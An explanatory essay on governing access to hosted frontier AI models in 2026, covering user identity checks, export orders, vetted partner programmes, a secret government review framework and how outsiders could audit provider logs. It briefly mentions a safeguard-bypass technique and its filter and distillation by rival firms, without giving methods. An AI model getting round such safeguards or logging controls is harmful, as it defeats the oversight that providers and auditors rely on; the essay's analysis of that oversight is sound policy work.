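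Anthropic was already introducing identity checks for other reasons. Its new privacy policy, which the marketing news site PPC Land dates to 8 June, allows it to ask some users for a government identity document, a photo or video of their face, and a template of their facial geometry. Anthropic published these changes four days before the order, although the law firm HSF Kramer presumed that it had made them to comply. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* correctly doubted that the checks would bring the model back.

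Anthropic hired Persona Identities to run the identity checks. Users need a physical government identity document, not a photocopy, a student card or a driving licence on a phone. Anthropic says that Persona holds the document and the user's selfie, and that Anthropic sets the rules for their use. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company may also ask users for government identification and makes no exceptions.

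This reduces users' privacy. People cannot change their faces after a data leak as they would a password, and European law gives biometric data special protection. Tanya Chib, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, points out that consent under that law is valid only if refusing carries no penalty, and that the policy does not specify what happens to users who refuse. It would be hard to call consent free if refusing meant losing a model that the user needs for work.

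The new policy would not have covered the developer in Toronto if her employer had a business account. Anthropic says the policy applies to consumer accounts but not to its business plans or developer platform. Even checking every account would identify only the person who opened it, who may not be the person using it.

Products built on an API make the user even harder to identify. When the mechanic in Casablanca asks about a pump, the Californian provider sees a request from the firm in Lyon. To sort users by nationality, the provider would have to make the firm check every mechanic, then trust the firm's results. If the firm bought its access through a cloud company, a third business would be involved. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that companies may need controls on every internal tool and agent that passes prompts to a restricted model. An agent that sends a prompt whenever an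 invoice arrives has no user at the moment of the request, so it is unclear whose nationality would count.

Steptoe, another law firm, noted that global firms might have to base staff access to tools on citizenship rather than role. An employer could check citizenship more accurately than a chatbot company could, because it has its employees' identity documents. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70 per cent, and conclude that a ban on foreigners locks out most of the engineers. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or have green cards, but the laboratories would still lose a great many people.

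All this effort would give an overseer information of doubtful value. Christakis calls nationality a poor proxy for dangerous use, since the order shut out French and British defenders of critical infrastructure. Knowing what a customer does and whether anyone can hold them responsible for it would be more useful for preventing misuse.

### Vetted customers

Anthropic asked roughly those questions when it chose the members of Project Glasswing. The programme began in early April with about 50 organisations, which used an early version of Mythos to search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

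The new group included suppliers of power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The countries included India, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, according to the Free Press Journal. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, named Samsung and NATO as members.

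This kind of vetting gives an overseer much more information than a passport check does. The provider knows each organisation, what it plans to do with the model and whom to call if something goes wrong. But the provider still relies on each organisation to control its own staff.

Expanding access this way is also slow. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. It took two months to go from its first 50 partners to inviting another 150, and at that pace reaching 100,000 would take more than a century. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to go faster by approving organisations for specific defensive tasks. A small hospital would probably benefit more if its software supplier used Mythos to repair the software than if the hospital had its own account.

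The June order overrode some of Anthropic's choices about who could use Mythos 5. Foreign partners that had passed its checks lost access, and Commerce let American organisations regain it first. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of power from the companies to the government, which was also influencing who could use OpenAI's newest model.

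### Executive Order 14409

The government had already given itself a role in choosing such partners. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the models most capable of hacking.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, and the public may have to wait longer than those partners.

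Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued for the records and received 132 pages, which Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) revealed the framework only "very partly".

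Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because safeguards tested on an early version may not work the same way on the released version.

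*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework excludes open models. This seems backwards, since an overseer can do almost nothing once a developer has published the weights.

The exemption leaves American developers unable to submit an open model for review before releasing it. One defence is that a voluntary American scheme could not have reached the strongest open models, since many are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But that doesn't explain why American models should be excluded. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exemption could help Chinese companies, because they would avoid a review that American rivals with closed models had to consider.

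Secrecy also affects competition, because a small company cannot prepare for a test if only its larger competitors have read the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, although Trump had disclaimed any mandatory licence. It cites the June order and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

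The administration can reply that OpenAI agreed to a request and that the order gives nobody the power to refuse a release. It called the June order "a last resort", according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations. The reply is legally sound, because a company that ignores the framework breaks none of its rules. But the company must also consider what Commerce might do next, and HSF Kramer warns that staying out of the framework carries significant risk.

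The arrangement is in one respect worse for developers than a licence. A company that gets a licence can normally rely on it, and one that is refused can usually learn why and appeal. Anthropic let the government test Fable before the launch and still lost it three days after. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives only one political party early access to a model before an election. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model for a while, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review the decision.

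Even without favouritism, the framework may miss things. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that important developers could decline to take part, or that the criteria could be too narrow or the month too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would give thieves an attractive target.

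### Depending on someone else's servers

Hosted access allows more oversight than any other way of supplying a strong model widely, but it also gives the provider power over its customers and gives the provider's government power over both. Anthropic decided which companies were important enough to include in Glasswing. It may have chosen well, but the companies it left out could not download Mythos and try the model themselves.

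In Europe, the June shutdown seemed to prove that this dependence was dangerous. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called it a "kill switch", according to Christakis. Jordan Bardella on the far right urged support for the French AI company Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said the episode showed why Europe needed more of its own technology.

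Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, replied that the order was probably not aimed at Europe. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. Export control, which applies to foreigners, was the strongest power it could use immediately. He also thinks a European government with the same warning would have been under pressure to act, although he doesn't defend the secrecy or the lack of notice to allies.

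He is probably right about the motive, but the motive matters little to a hospital in Lyon that loses a model. His point that Americans lost the models too was true for only two weeks, until Commerce began restoring Mythos to American organisations.

Companies offering alternatives saw an opportunity in the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Zhipu released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted independence.

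Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence. The advertising may well have been a response, but large models take time to train, so these companies must have been working on theirs before the order. The same caution applies to their figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June, and low prices could explain a lot of it. The figures show that customers had alternatives, but not how many switched because of the order.

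Past export controls give some support to the fear that they will leave. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, lists earlier products, including night-vision equipment and communications satellites, for which strict rules encouraged buyers to find or build alternatives. But he also thinks that exporting freely lets dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and he doesn't see either choice as clearly better.

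Moving to open weights protects users from a shutdown but weakens outside oversight. If a bank in Frankfurt replaces Fable with a downloaded model because it fears another shutdown, it gains protection against the US government, and its own staff can keep whatever logs they like. But nobody outside the bank can limit what it does with the model, or repair the model without the bank's help. This matters little for a bank, but a criminal who makes the same switch escapes oversight altogether, and criminals had reason to switch even without the June order.

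Christakis warns that Europe would be foolish to give up the strongest models now, because its banks and hospitals need them to find security flaws before attackers do. A sensible customer could use a hosted model for its best work and keep a weaker downloaded one as a backup. Signing up with a second American provider would help less, since the US government could cut off both.

### What outsiders can verify

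An outside evaluator can learn a lot about a hosted model by using it. If she knows the technique that Amazon's researchers found, she can try it a thousand times and count how often the new filter blocks it. Government researchers also tested Fable's safeguards, but the public knows their conclusions only through Anthropic.

She cannot learn how other people used the model. She can't tell from her thousand attempts whether anyone used the technique before Anthropic blocked it, or how many honest customers the new filter has turned away. She also can't confirm Anthropic's counts of the exchanges that Chinese companies used for distillation. Only the provider can count these things, and it may want a high number when it asks for protection against distillation and a low one when it defends its safeguards.

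Investigators also have limited time to use the logs. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for Fable so that it could study and stop attacks. If a victim discovers a break-in 40 days after it happened, the ordinary logs may already be gone, unless Anthropic's systems flagged the exchange. Keeping everything for years would help investigators, but it would also create a large store of customers' private business that a thief could steal or a government could demand.

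When a model's weights are published, an evaluator can examine it as closely as she likes without asking permission, and her results stay valid for every unaltered copy. But there is no central log of its use, so neither she nor the developer can tell what people are doing with the model.

Some evidence about hosted models exists outside the provider. A company attacked by an agent has its own records, which an investigator can compare with the provider's. A provider could also publish a digital fingerprint of its logs each day, a short code that would no longer match the logs if anyone edited them. An auditor could then confirm that the logs had not changed since that day, but not that they were complete to begin with. To check completeness, she could send the model requests through ordinary accounts, without telling the provider, and later see whether they appeared in the logs.

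Companies have so far promised less than this. Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier testing agreements with the government did not require anyone to publish the results, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2026 both companies, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An auditor who asks for the logs and gets a summary could therefore do little except say so publicly, if her contract allows it.
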